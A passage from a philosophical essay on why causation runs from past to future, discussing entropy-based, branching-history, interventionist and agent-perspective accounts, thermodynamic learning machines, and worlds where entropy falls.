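Suppose someone holds a ticket for yesterday's lottery and is choosing between tea and coffee. M includes the ink on the winning form, so the probability that the ticket won is practically 0 or 1, whatever they drink. But M doesn't settle whether they will be awake at midnight, and coffee makes it more likely that they will be. The past therefore depends on the choice hardly at all, while the future does depend on it. Every history obeys the laws exactly, so no miracles are necessary.

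### Causal models from branching histories

To cover changes other than decisions, Loewer goes back to the latest time before A at which A still had a large enough probability. Heitmann adjusts this to the latest time at which both A and not-A had a non-negligible probability, and calls it the *branch point*. The probability of B if A had happened is then the probability of B given A and the actual macrostate at the branch point.

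Heitmann uses this definition to build causal models, and tests it on a set of textbook figures for 700 patients:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Patients who took the drug did better overall but worse at each level of blood pressure. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It also appeared among the smokers in the country and the city. Whether we should compare the totals or the separate levels depends on whether the drug affects blood pressure or blood pressure affects who takes the drug.

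Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, takes the drug and recovers. For simplicity, Heitmann treats the frequencies in the table as the probabilities of the branches. In the first case, blood pressure is measured before the patient takes the drug, so the branch point for blood pressure is just before the measurement. From there, the probability of taking the drug is 76 percent (270/357) if blood pressure is low and 23 percent (80/343) if it is high, so blood pressure affects whether the patient takes the drug.

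We evaluate the drug's effect on blood pressure at the branch point for taking the drug. This comes after the measurement, because the patient could have changed their mind at the last second. By then, low blood pressure is part of the macrostate, so its probability is 1 whether or not the patient takes the drug, and the drug has no effect on it. The drug does lower this patient's chance of recovery, from about 93 to 87 percent.

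If the patient instead takes the drug before the measurement, the drug raises the chance of low blood pressure from 25 percent (87/350) to 77 percent (270/350), and the chance of recovery from 78 to 83 percent. A statistician who knew the order of events would give the same answers, but Heitmann gets them without assuming that causes come first. The answers depend on whether the other event is already settled at the branch point.

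This does better than Woodward's conditions, which don't explain why an intervention doesn't change the past. But it works only for changes that can happen at short notice. Suppose a woman is in London at noon. To be in Paris instead, she would have had to leave hours earlier, so the branch point is early in the morning. So whether she caught a nine o'clock train depends on where she is at noon, and by Heitmann's criterion her being in Paris at noon would be a cause of her having caught the train.

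Heitmann recognises that the result depends on how long before the change the other event happened and on how much of the past must differ to allow the change. Heitmann replies that causal models usually concern small, local changes, such as a decision to take a pill, as most experiments do. An interventionist could also object that catching a train affects where someone is at noon, so her being in Paris isn't the result of an intervention. But a real intervention would have to put her in Paris without a journey, which would bring back Lewis's miracles.

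### A stone in a pond

Rovelli defends a similar view with a simpler example. A stone falls into a calm pond at noon, rings spread out from the point where it lands, and eventually the water is calm again. What would have happened without the stone? The laws give an answer only if we also specify the state of the pond at some time, and we can do this in two ways:

- We can keep everything before noon the same. The water then stays calm.
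- We can keep everything after noon the same. Rings then spread out from a place where nothing landed, and the water must have had a history that produced them.

The laws allow a history of the second kind, but it is very implausible, because water left alone settles down. Rovelli concludes that we hold the past fixed because that is the only way to get histories like those we see around us.

The stone matters because it is far out of equilibrium with the water. A stone of 0.1 kilograms moving at 5 metres per second carries 1.25 joules. The random motion of a single molecule carries roughly kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The stone therefore carries about 3 × 10²⁰ times as much. Its energy goes into the waves and then into heat. The odds against the water's heat supplying the same energy to the rings by chance are a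 number with more than 10²⁰ digits.

By contrast, a stone with an energy of only kT would move about a centimetre a year, and its arrival could not be distinguished from the random motion of the molecules. Rovelli says that there would then be no time orientation and no causation to speak of.

The pond illustrates the view, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the Albert–Loewer theory does. It gives us a reason to hold the past fixed rather than the future, as we did with the body whose middle position we changed. Albert and Loewer hold only the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis fixed, and then derive that the recorded past would be the same.

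### Is entropy the only possible source?

Rovelli also offers a general proof. Causation has a direction in time, and the rise of entropy is the only source of such a direction that is compatible with physics, so causation must get its direction from the rise of entropy.

This view depends on the claim that causation gets its direction only from the low-entropy past. One apparent exception is the slight violation of time-reversal invariance in particle physics. Rovelli replies that the reverse of any process is still possible if we also exchange positive and negative charges and left and right. Which charge we call positive is a convention, so he thinks the violation doesn't single out a direction of time.

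Tim Maudlin rejects the claim because he thinks the laws themselves produce later states from earlier ones. If quantum measurements really make superpositions collapse, as Papineau's theory might require, the laws would also have a direction that doesn't come from entropy. Rovelli says the alternatives are either unconvincing or depend on the low-entropy past, but that has to be shown for each one.

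Fernandes has a better argument against relying on a basic direction of time. We could notice such a direction only if it affected physical things, such as how matter moves and is arranged. So even if Maudlin is right that time has a basic direction, we would still need a physical explanation of why these things differ between past and future. The argument doesn't prove that entropy is that explanation.

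### What the present macrostate screens off

*Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (Ismael 2023) connects these ideas to interventionism by asking whether earlier variables would change if we cut a variable's ties to later variables, rather than to earlier ones, and then changed it. They would not, provided that we hold fixed the present macrostate and the low-entropy past. Together these determine every past event that has left a macroscopic record, so they screen off such events from anything we do now. In symbols, P(E | M & d) = P(E | M), where E is any such event, M is the present macrostate together with the low-entropy past, and d is any intervention.

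For example, walking along a beach makes it more likely that someone will find footprints there an hour later. It doesn't change the probability that there was a storm last week, because the driftwood on the beach already shows that there was. Ismael describes the effects of our actions as the records those actions will leave.

The result depends on describing the world using macrostates, so the direction of causation might seem to come from the description. Ismael accepts that unusual descriptions could reverse it. For example, we could take all the histories that lead out of an ordinary macrostate, reverse them, follow them for a hundred years, and call the resulting set of microstates a "macrostate". But this set would consist of countless thin threads scattered among the possible arrangements. Ordinary macroscopic variables are special because we can use them to predict one another. Knowing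 the position of every molecule in a cup of tea would hardly improve our forecast of its temperature, unless we also knew about every molecule that was about to hit it.

Loewer's probabilities and Ismael's result rule out influence only over past events that have left a record. Mathias Frisch has argued that a low-entropy past therefore doesn't prevent us from influencing the past. Suppose a pianist is playing a piece from memory, and one passage is repeated with a different ending the second time. She has lost track and thinks it equally likely that this is the first or the second time through, but she still plays the right ending 90 percent of the time. The probability that she has already played the passage once is then 90 percent if she plays the second ending and 10 percent if she plays the first. Unless something in the present macrostate records how often she has played it, her choice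 of ending seems to make a difference to the past.

One reply is that the present macrostate almost always contains some record of the past event. The macrostate includes the whole world, not only what the pianist knows, so it includes a listener's memory, the position of the clock's hands and perhaps the temperature of the strings. This works in most cases, but it makes our inability to affect the past depend on whether anything happened to record it. If every trace disappeared, the pianist would gain an influence over the past that she didn't have while a listener still remembered.

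Interventionists can say that the pianist's choice of ending isn't an intervention, because what she has already played influences it. If she chose by tossing a coin, the correlation between the ending and what she played earlier would disappear. This seems right, but we then need to explain why the coin toss is unrelated to what she played earlier, and low entropy alone doesn't explain that.

### Low entropy and initial randomness

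Frisch suggested in 2014 that we could explain the direction of causal reasoning just as well by assuming that systems are microscopically random at the beginning but not at the end. Ismael reports this in *Causation in a Physical World* and adds that the philosopher of physics David Wallace also relies mainly on the randomness or uniformity of the early universe rather than on its entropy. Ismael thinks nothing substantive depends on which assumption we treat as fundamental.

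However, the box of particles has a direction in time only if it has both a low-entropy start and random moves. If all 100 particles start on the left but the moves are arranged so that any particle that crosses over immediately comes back, the particles never spread out. If the moves are random but the particles start evenly spread, the box looks much the same in both directions of time. Albert's theory includes both a low-entropy start and randomness, which comes from the statistical postulate. Heitmann notes that Albert and Wallace agree that we need both but disagree about what we have to postulate. Wallace thinks that if we assume a simple initial probability distribution, we can infer the low-entropy past from astronomical evidence, but Albert thinks we can't trust that evidence unless we already accept the Past Hypothesis.

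Randomness at the start also helps to explain why the independent noise in Papineau's equations lies in the past. If all the initial microstates are equally probable, influences that have not yet interacted will normally be uncorrelated. After they interact, they are correlated, but usually in microscopic detail that makes no difference to later large-scale events. Ludwig Boltzmann relied on this in the nineteenth century when he derived the rise of entropy in a gas by assuming that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. This can't be exactly true at every moment, because earlier collisions leave correlations behind. Ignoring those correlations still gives good predictions of what a gas will do, but it gives false conclusions about what the gas did in the past.

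Wallace conjectures that we can always ignore such correlations if the universe began with a simple probability distribution. Heitmann uses this conjecture to support a weak form of the causal Markov condition, which guarantees only that *some* choice of variables satisfies the condition. Suppose that a cue ball can either pocket two adjacent balls together or pocket neither. If we know only that it hit them, whether one goes in is correlated with whether the other does, but knowing its exact momentum would screen off this correlation.

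Someone could still object that this assumes the direction it is meant to explain. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, describes Albert's account as the most influential one and traces its asymmetry to holding the Past Hypothesis fixed when we evaluate counterfactuals. We can hold the far future fixed as well, but this makes almost no difference, because nearly every microstate leads to high entropy eventually, whereas low entropy at the beginning rules out almost all microstates. This difference between the beginning and the far future is a fact about the universe, though the theory doesn't explain why it holds.

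### Interventions that cost energy

*Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (Rancati, Welling and Locatello, 2026) builds thermodynamics into the causal model. A Hamiltonian is a function that gives a system's total energy and determines how it moves. In these models, each variable exchanges energy with an unobserved "bath", such as the air around a swinging pendulum, which takes the place of a noise term. An intervention on a variable changes part of the Hamiltonian over time, for example by tightening a spring, while the equations of motion stay the same. One variable affects another if controlling the first differently over time would change the probabilities for the whole history of the second.

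An intervention of this kind can require work. Changing the spring does, and we can calculate how much from the Hamiltonian. An intervention that responds to the system also uses information about it. The standard example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lets only fast molecules through a door and so seems to lower a gas's entropy without raising entropy elsewhere. This process is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics only when we include the entropy produced in handling the demon's information.

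Rancati and colleagues also measure entropy production, which compares the probability of a history with the probability of its reverse when the controls also run backwards. In one simulation, they drove a chain of oscillators to the same final setting in two ways, once smoothly and once by overshooting and returning. The average final position did not detectably differ (a difference of −0.012, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.012), but entropy production clearly did (a difference of −0.366). In simulated networks of 15 variables, they used small changes in entropy production to infer direct links between variables. They found about 96 percent of the true links, and about 77 percent of the links they reported were real.

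These results show that entropy production is a useful sign of causal influence. They give less support to the paper's further claim that cause and effect arise from the thermodynamic arrow. The definition of a causal effect doesn't mention entropy, and two interventions can have different effects with the same entropy production. The models also assume that the baths start independent of one another and of the variables. This is again the assumption of initial randomness, so the models measure the direction in time without explaining where it comes from.

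### Collisions without friction

A collision between two stones on frictionless ice creates no entropy, yet people still say that the moving stone set the other in motion. Rovelli attributes this to our own orientation in time as agents. On the Albert–Loewer theory, the collision could instead get its direction from its surroundings, though it has none of its own. If someone beside the ice chose to push the moving stone aside just before it hit, that choice would change whether the other stone moved a second later. It wouldn't change who had set the first stone sliding a minute earlier, because the memory or boot marks of whoever did it would already have settled that.

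This doesn't help with Weaver's example of molecules colliding in a gas at equilibrium, where there are no records nearby. Albert and Loewer would have to agree with Rovelli that those collisions have no causal direction.

### Can the early universe settle what happens in a pond?

The Past Hypothesis concerns the whole universe billions of years ago, so it may seem too remote to determine what a stone can do to a pond today. The entropy of a particular thing can also fall while the total rises, as happens inside a refrigerator. In a survey, Ismael acknowledges that the account of small systems may not follow from the account of the universe, and points out that we could apply the same reasoning directly to each nearly isolated system. For a glass of ice water, for instance, we would treat all the microstates compatible with its macrostate as equally probable when someone drops in the ice.

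The local version is closer to what physicists calculate. But it treats the glass's microscopic state as random when the glass becomes isolated and not when its isolation ends, which is the asymmetry it was meant to explain. It also doesn't explain why ice melts in the same direction of time in every glass. The cosmic version explains this by the glasses' common history. The freezer that made the ice ran on fuel or sunlight, which were available only because the universe began so far from equilibrium.

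Nobody has derived the behaviour of a glass of water from the state of the early universe, and the argument that it must follow relies on unproved mathematical conjectures. Fernandes considers the statistical-mechanical explanation still incomplete. The missing steps seem a greater difficulty for the theory than the distance in time, since a cause billions of years ago can have effects today.

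## The view that the direction comes from the standpoint of agents

People know, without any theory of the early universe, that it is pointless to act in order to affect the past. Some philosophers therefore try to explain the direction of causation by the situation of someone deciding what to do. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that the difference between cause and effect arises "from the situation when we are deliberating".

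Price and Weslake explain how causation could get its direction from a standpoint. A street has a left side and a right side only for someone facing along it, and the sides swap when they turn round. Similarly, the link between two events might have no direction, and one event might count as the cause only for someone who acts in time. This view is called causal perspectivalism.

### Deciding where to put the needle

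Suppose someone is wondering whether to push a barometer's needle down. A low reading is normally evidence of low pressure, and so of a storm. But if she decides where the needle goes, its position is evidence only of her decision, so she has to ignore its usual correlation with storms. According to Rovelli, the philosopher Huw Price credits Ramsey with this insight. Deliberating about an action makes us set aside some of the evidence that correlations normally provide, and this is how we get from correlations to causes.

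Price used the idea in *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991) to rid probabilistic theories of spurious causes, and he and Peter Menzies built a theory on it in 1993. They hold that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They measure effectiveness by the *agent probability* of B given A, which is the probability B would have if someone chose to make A happen, as a free act that starts afresh. If this is higher than B's overall probability, A causes B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious.

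In the earlier example, storms follow 66 percent of low readings but occur on only 31 percent of days. The agent probability of a storm given a low reading is also 31 percent, because an agent who sets the reading learns nothing about the pressure, so the reading is a spurious cause. The agent probability of a storm given low pressure is 80 percent, so the pressure is a real cause. Pearl's do-notation gives the same numbers, but it uses a model that already contains causal arrows. Menzies and Price hoped to derive the arrows from the agent's standpoint.

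Fernandes gives a related theory in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*. On this theory, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that they will stay dry.

The definition of agent probabilities has a gap. An act that "starts afresh" has no ties to what came before, but it keeps its ties to what comes after. We could equally imagine the reverse. Without a reason to prefer the first kind of act, the theory has assumed the direction of time.

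### What a deliberator holds fixed

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) looks for that reason in the structure of deliberation. A deliberator divides the facts into options, which she takes her decision to settle, and fixtures, which are everything else. Whatever she knows, or could find out before choosing, has to be a fixture, because she can't both base her decision on a fact and regard the decision as settling it.

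We have memories and records of the past but nothing comparable for the future. So when we decide what to do, we take most past events as fixed, and our options are in the future. Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. Her neighbour can take this as evidence that the morning's forecast was bad. She can't reason that way herself, because she has heard the forecast or could look it up, and leaving the umbrella behind would not improve it. But she can't look up whether she will get wet, so the link between the umbrella and dry clothes still matters to her decision.

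The same reasoning applies to the body that moves up two units per step. Someone who saw it start at 0 and can set its middle position to 3 will conclude that it ends at 5. This view does better than Hume's definition because it explains both why we call the earlier event the cause and why we don't try to influence yesterday's lottery.

The explanation is weaker for past events nobody could find out about. Suppose no trace remained of what the pianist who lost her place had already played. Under Price's template, she would then have no reason to count it as a fixture. Albert and Loewer's theory has the same difficulty.

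### Woodward's objections

One of Woodward's two main objections to the agency theory is that a free act can still be confounded, as when an experimenter sets a barometer needle to match the air pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers adding a condition that the act must be uncorrelated with other causes. That condition has nothing to do with freedom in the usual sense, and it doesn't exclude acts that affect the outcome by another route, as in the placebo effect.

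The other objection is that there were causes before there were agents. The very early universe was too hot even for atoms, so it is unclear what we should imagine when we ask what an agent could have brought about there. Woodward adds that if our abilities created causal connections, we would have god-like powers.

In reply to the first objection, Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, says that Woodward is "entirely right" about confounded acts. But he thinks the point fits a comparison with colour that he and Menzies made in 1993. On a common theory, something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Shop lights can make a tie look the wrong colour, but we learn when to distrust appearances. Price thinks that we likewise begin by assuming that whatever follows our free acts is their effect, and then learn which acts are misleading. Woodward had suggested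 that people make the first assumption by default. Someone who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a light come on will usually be right to think that the switch controls it.

This is a larger concession than Price suggests. To say which free acts are misleading, we need something like Woodward's four conditions, and a coin toss or a gust of wind can meet those as well as a free act can. So the freedom of the act no longer separates causes from correlations.

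Price has also given up trying to define causation in terms of agency. He now describes his project as "philosophical anthropology", which aims to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. This removes the worry about circularity, because our ancestors had to be agents but didn't need a concept of agency, and a theorist may use causal words to describe them. But the explanation may be incomplete. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that our experience as agents can't account for all the rules we follow when we talk about causes.

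Price's reply to the objection about the early universe also relies on a comparison with colour. Sunsets were red before there were eyes, because we apply our present standard when we describe them. We can apply our present concept of cause to the early universe in the same way, because the human element is in the concept and not in the things it describes.

Price makes a similar point with the word "foreigner", which people on each side of a border use for people on the other side. Foreigners are real, but a person is a foreigner only relative to a place. In 1993 he and Menzies thought that any agents would find the same causes, but Price now thinks that agents with the opposite orientation in time would reverse our causes and effects.

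Woodward also asks why evolution would lead us to distinguish causes from correlations if only correlations exist. Price answers that a concept can be useful because it depends on the user's situation. "Here" and "now" don't appear on any map, but someone using a map has to know where "here" is.

### What remains in dispute

Price and Woodward now agree that causal claims concern what would happen under interventions, that some free acts aren't interventions, and that there were causes before there were people. They disagree about whether the asymmetry between cause and effect is in the world or in our use of the concept. Woodward thinks that our actions exploit a relation that exists independently of our perspective. Price thinks that nature allows at least two ways of picking out interventions, one for each direction of time, and that our situation determines which we use.

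Price argues that Woodward's position leads to scepticism. We assume that causes come before effects inside the sun, where nobody can intervene. If this is a further fact about the sun, we need a reason to think that causation there resembles causation here, and Price thinks he could use any principle Woodward might offer. He imagines a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes. If we sent one of two matched clocks through each wormhole, they would arrive running in opposite directions of time. What we could bring about in that region would depend on which wormhole we used, and Price sees no reason to call either answer the right one.

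The example shows that an intervention-based concept might not give every place a single causal direction, but it gives less support to the claim that causal connections depend on us. People arriving by different wormholes could agree about which things are connected and disagree only about which end of each connection is the cause. Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, distinguishes several ways a structure can be perspectival and defends an intermediate view of this kind. According to Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Ismael holds that the connections we exploit belong to an unchanging structure, which we divide into causes and effects according to our own limitations.

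Price also thinks perspective matters in everyday cases. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we don't regard that as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that such judgments depend on our interests. But our interests affect which causes we mention, not whether the stranger's visit would have saved the patient, and they have no bearing on the direction of causation in time.

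### A machine that acts and senses

If the standpoint that matters is an agent's, it need not be a human one. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a minimal "causal agent" that is a machine. Evans, a philosopher, joined them in developing the idea. The machine has three main parts:

- *Sensors*, on which the world does work. For example, an incoming particle might knock a small arm up a notch.
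- *Actuators*, which do work on the world. A spring might hold an arm up until the machine releases it, and the falling arm then knocks a particle away.
- A *learning machine*, which predicts what the sensors will record after each action and adjusts its settings when the prediction is wrong.

A source of low-entropy energy, such as a battery, resets the sensors and actuators and keeps the machine far from equilibrium. Such a machine could not exist in a universe at thermal equilibrium.

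In the simplest example, a source fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back to the source, and fast ones cross it and are lost, along with their energy. At first the source fires both kinds equally often. Each time a particle fails to return, feedback multiplies the probability of firing a fast one by 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1, this probability falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent after 20 losses. The machine's settings now reflect a fact about its surroundings, that fast particles don't return.

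This machine can represent that fact only by firing fewer fast particles. *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans, 2023) then describes a learning machine with an adjustable weight, w, which links each action to a predicted sensation. If w is positive, the machine predicts that the sensation will match the action, and if w is negative, it predicts the opposite. If w is zero, the action makes no difference to the prediction.

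A machine that only observed barometers and storms would find them correlated, but one that pushed the barometer's needle up or down at random would settle on a weight of zero, because storms are equally common either way. This is why Milburn and colleagues insist that a causal agent needs more than sensors.

### Learning errors and heat

Milburn and colleagues also connect learning with thermodynamics. Their basic component is a noisy switch with two output states, whose energies are +E and −E. The weight and the input determine the probability of each state. Let m be the average output over many trials, counting the states as +1 and −1, and let t be the correct answer, also +1 or −1. The average error is then

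ε = ½(1 − t × m)

An untrained switch has m = 0 and is wrong half the time. After each batch of trials, feedback changes the weight in the direction that reduces ε fastest. For this kind of switch, each step reduces the error by an amount proportional to (1 − m²)², so progress slows as the switch improves. When the switch is right 95 percent of the time, a step reduces the error by only about 4 percent as much as the first step did.

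Changing the probabilities to reduce the error also changes the switch's average energy by 2E times the reduction. Milburn and colleagues conclude that minimising error is equivalent to minimising the power the machine dissipates.

The derivation supports a weaker claim. It relates the error to the switch's energy, not to the heat the switch gives off. If the correct answer is the high-energy state, the switch's energy rises as the error falls. They also chose the feedback rule because it reduces error, so the equations don't show that thermodynamics alone would drive a machine to learn.

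Their more general argument is stronger. Suppose a machine is learning to sort pictures of sheep and goats. At first it is right half the time, so the record of its successes and mistakes has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it improves until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.06. The second law requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the record loses, so learning has to produce heat. The error can't fall to zero, because that would require a state of zero entropy, which no finite process can reach.

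Evans and colleagues add that noise is essential to learning, and that a machine learns better the more heat it can produce. This seems to conflict with the claim that the best learners dissipate the least power. The two claims are compatible if training takes a lot of energy but a trained machine wastes less on actions that don't work, as in the example of the particles and the hill.

### Perspective as a property of hardware

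In the 2020 paper, a machine's perspective consists of its own records, which differ for every machine. The later papers assign a perspective to a whole class of machines. Machines with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning parts, in the same environment, will settle on nearly the same causal relations even if their histories differ. Evans and colleagues consider this agreement a kind of objectivity.

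On this account, a machine's perspective consists of its orientation in time and its physical capabilities. Effects have to lie thermodynamically downstream of the machine's actuators and upstream of its sensors, so it can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. Its physical capabilities limit which causal relations it can find, so a machine that can only emit and detect light will find only those that involve light. Scientific instruments widen a perspective but cannot eliminate it.

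Differences in physical capability do not seem to make causation itself perspectival. A machine that uses light and one that uses sound may detect different causes, but their findings need not conflict, just as an astronomer's and a geologist's need not. Only a difference in orientation in time could lead two machines to opposite conclusions about which of two events caused the other.

Milburn and colleagues also claim that causal relations *just are* the settings of the learning machine. Woodward's objection about confounding applies here too. Suppose the damp air that comes with low pressure makes one kind of machine's actuators stick, so that they push the barometer needle down more often before storms. Every machine of this kind would learn that low readings precede storms. If causal relations were just these settings, the machines could not be wrong, and barometers would cause storms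 for them. To avoid this, we could require the actuators to fire independently of the weather, but that is one of the conditions for an intervention. More plausibly, the settings *represent* causal relations, and the world determines whether they do so correctly.

### The cost of a choice

Rovelli agrees with Price that we understand causation by asking why deliberating creatures need it, but adds that these creatures are physical systems whose own direction in time needs explaining. Agents know the past better than the future, they can choose, and their choices affect the future and not the past. Rovelli traces all three features to entropy.

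Knowledge of the past depends on traces. These form because entropy was low in the past and because systems stay separate and take a long time to reach equilibrium. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) describes agency as a mechanism that turns low entropy into information.

Rovelli (2023) argues in *The thermodynamic cost of choosing* that choosing also depends on entropy. He defines a choice as a process whose outcome is stable and cannot be predicted from a macroscopic description. A coin toss is a choice in this sense, but a thermostat's response is not, because it follows a predictable mechanism. When a choice occurs, one macrostate can lead to either of two others. Each contains only some of the original microstates, so entropy appears to fall. Unless something stabilises the outcome, this is only a passing fluctuation and the system soon drifts back. A tossed coin, for example, gives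 a result only after it hits the ground and loses its energy.

Rovelli's example is a fast ball in a box with two small windows and a pendulum at each. The position and velocity of the ball, which we don't know, determine which pendulum it hits first. The ball passes some energy, ΔE, to that pendulum, which records the result. If the pendulum has temperature T and the ball has a higher temperature T′, entropy rises by

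ΔS = ΔE/T − ΔE/T′

The result is one bit of information, so the second law requires ΔS to be at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second term is smallest when the ball is very hot, so ΔE must be at least kT ln 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The physicist Rolf Landauer had found the same minimum for erasing one bit of information. Rovelli points out that choosing and erasing both raise entropy, although choosing looks like the reverse of erasing because two possibilities branch apart instead of merging. A machine that repeatedly made a choice and erased it would produce heat at every step.

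This argument uses the second law as a premise, so it can't explain why entropy rises in one direction. It also applies to coin tosses and isn't specific to weighing reasons. But it shows that a deliberator can't supply a direction of time independently of thermodynamics, because nothing could make a lasting choice without producing entropy.

### Is the agent redundant?

If entropy gives agents their direction, perhaps we could leave agents out and say that entropy gives causation its direction. Rovelli thinks that entropy does this in two ways. We can read causation *in* the world because dissipation around us has a direction, and we also read it *on* the world because we are deliberating agents (*Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024)).

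Rovelli accepts that once we have the concept of a cause, we can apply it without thinking of anyone deliberating. For example, we can say that a meteorite causes a crater on the moon, treating the meteorite as an outside influence by ignoring its earlier history. No agent seems to be needed here, since the impact turns the meteorite's energy into heat and leaves a trace, as a stone does when it falls into a pond. Agents help explain why anyone has a concept that groups craters with storms and blood clots, but they aren't needed to explain why the crater came after the impact.

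The agent matters more to the direction of causation when nothing nearby has a direction in time, as when two molecules collide in a gas at equilibrium. Albert and Loewer's theory gives causation no direction in this case, whereas Price and Rovelli can say that we extend our own standpoint to the gas.

No agent could live in such a gas, so the standpoint has to belong to someone outside it. Rovelli observes that when we imagine watching a universe at equilibrium, we imagine an observer who is still producing entropy. On this view, the direction we see in the collisions comes from the observer. Weaver could reply that the molecules change one another's velocities whether or not anyone imagines watching. Price and Rovelli can accept that the velocities before and after each collision differ, and deny only that the gas itself determines which velocities are the effect.

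## Would causes run backwards where entropy falls?

The rival accounts can agree on everything measurable about a gas at equilibrium, but they disagree more sharply about places where entropy falls. In a reversed film of the stone dropping into a calm pond, random motions of the water's molecules combine into faint rings, the rings close in on one point, and the water there throws the stone into the air. The laws of motion allow every step. They also allow a whole world whose history is ours run backwards, in which eggs uncook and cream separates from coffee.

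According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time*, some philosophers ask whether entropy could fall in distant regions of space and time. Adults there might walk backwards on their way to becoming infants, while remembering the future.

### The rings or the stone?

Suppose we label the times so that the rings converge at 11:59 and the stone leaves the water at noon. Suppose also that 11:59 really is earlier, even though entropy is falling. The accounts then disagree about which event is the cause:

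- If causes come first by definition, the rings cause the stone's leap. Maudlin's laws, which produce later states from earlier ones, give the same answer. So do theories on which a cause passes energy to its effect, because the water gives the stone its energy.
- If causal direction comes from independent noise, the stone's leap causes the rings. The independent influences that lie in the past in our world lie in the future in this one.
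- If it comes from low entropy, the stone's leap again causes the rings. The low-entropy end of history, which Albert and Loewer hold fixed, is now in the future, so a change at noon makes a difference to 11:59.
- If it comes from the standpoint of agents, the answer depends on who is judging. Inhabitants who were reversed versions of us would remember the stone's flight and regard the rings as its effect. An outsider with our orientation in time would say that the rings threw out the stone.

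In 2020 the philosopher Matt Farr used independence to argue that reversing time does not change the direction of causation. This seems to imply that effects in the reversed world come before their causes. Farr avoids that result by treating a history and its reverse as two descriptions of one world, and using independence to tell which description has the direction of time right. But some quantities, such as momentum, spin and the direction of a magnetic field, differ between the two descriptions, so Farr has to deny that they are real, causally active properties of a system at an instant. This is a large concession, because physicists use these quantities in explanations all the time.

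### Price's trump card

Price thinks intelligent creatures living where entropy falls would have a standpoint as good as ours. The laws don't favour either direction of time, so they allow such regions. The creatures there would remember what we call the future and act to bring about events in what we call the past. Their causes would be our effects, and nothing in the laws would make them wrong. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (Williams 2022) quotes Price as calling this "something close to a trump card for perspectivalism".

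The machine that Milburn and colleagues describe makes the reversal of standpoint easier to picture. In a film of it run backwards, a sensor arm that a particle had knocked up a notch drops and knocks the particle away, so the sensor looks like an actuator. The actuators likewise look like sensors, so what we would call the machine's actions are its observations.

This is a good argument against the view that causes must point the same way everywhere. It is weaker against Albert and Loewer, who can agree that the inhabitants are right about their own region. Downhill is in opposite directions on the two sides of a ridge, but that doesn't make the direction a matter of perspective. To show that causal direction is a matter of perspective, Price also needs to claim that an outsider who says the rings threw out the stone is equally right.

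Price and Weslake also use a low-entropy future to argue against the entropy account. If a low-entropy past explains why we can't affect the past, a low-entropy future should prevent us from affecting the future, but they argue that it wouldn't. Suppose it is a law that we will meet Death at noon today. At 9:05 we are in Aleppo airport with a boarding pass for Damascus. Death refuses to fly, so he is already on the road to one city or the other, but we can't tell which. We can still choose whether to board. The constraint removes some options, but it also gives us influence over which road Death took this morning.

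The example shows that a constraint on the future needn't make us fatalists. However, Albert and Loewer's explanation relies on traces in the present macrostate as well as on the low-entropy past. The story about Death includes no traces of where the meeting will be, but a reversed world would be full of traces of the future. For example, half-formed rings on the water would show that a stone was about to leave it. Someone who could read these traces might well regard the stone's leap as settled.

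### Williams's reply

Williams thinks a reversed world would have no causation, rather than backwards causation, at least if we apply our own concept of it. He begins by noting that almost every microstate that fits a low-entropy macrostate leads to higher entropy, and that this would remain true if the forces between particles were slightly different.

Falling entropy requires much more. In Elga's example, an egg can uncook itself only if its molecules move in exactly the right way, although nothing earlier coordinated them. Those motions must also fit the forces between the molecules. If the forces were slightly stronger, the molecules would bounce at different angles and the egg would stay cooked. The microstates that lead to uncooking are scattered in tiny clusters and threads among others that look the same from outside, so a small change to one of them almost always leaves the egg cooked.

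Williams then considers an ordinary intervention in a reversed world, such as opening an office window. This moves the molecules of the glass and prevents some collisions that would otherwise have happened, so entropy begins to rise around the window. The disturbed molecules then disturb others farther out, and the region of rising entropy grows until entropy is rising everywhere.

Williams concludes that interventionist claims such as "temperature causes pressure" can't be meaningful in a world where entropy falls, because any local change would stop entropy from falling. Someone might preserve the fall by altering particles in many distant places at once, in exactly the right way, but that wouldn't be an intervention on one variable.

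### Reversing real processes

The disturbance would grow quickly. A molecule in air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions. A tiny sideways error changes the angle at which it bounces, and the error grows by a factor of a hundred or more before the next collision. An error of a trillionth of a diameter therefore becomes as large as the molecule after about six collisions, which take about a billionth of a second. The molecule then misses the next one it would otherwise have hit.

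Simulations of colliding discs, such as those in *Entropy and irreversibility in a dilute gas of hard disks* (Orban and Bellemans, 1969), can reverse every velocity at once. With exact arithmetic, the discs would then retrace their paths to the starting arrangement. Errors added at the moment of reversal grow as they do in air, and if they are large enough, the discs never get back.

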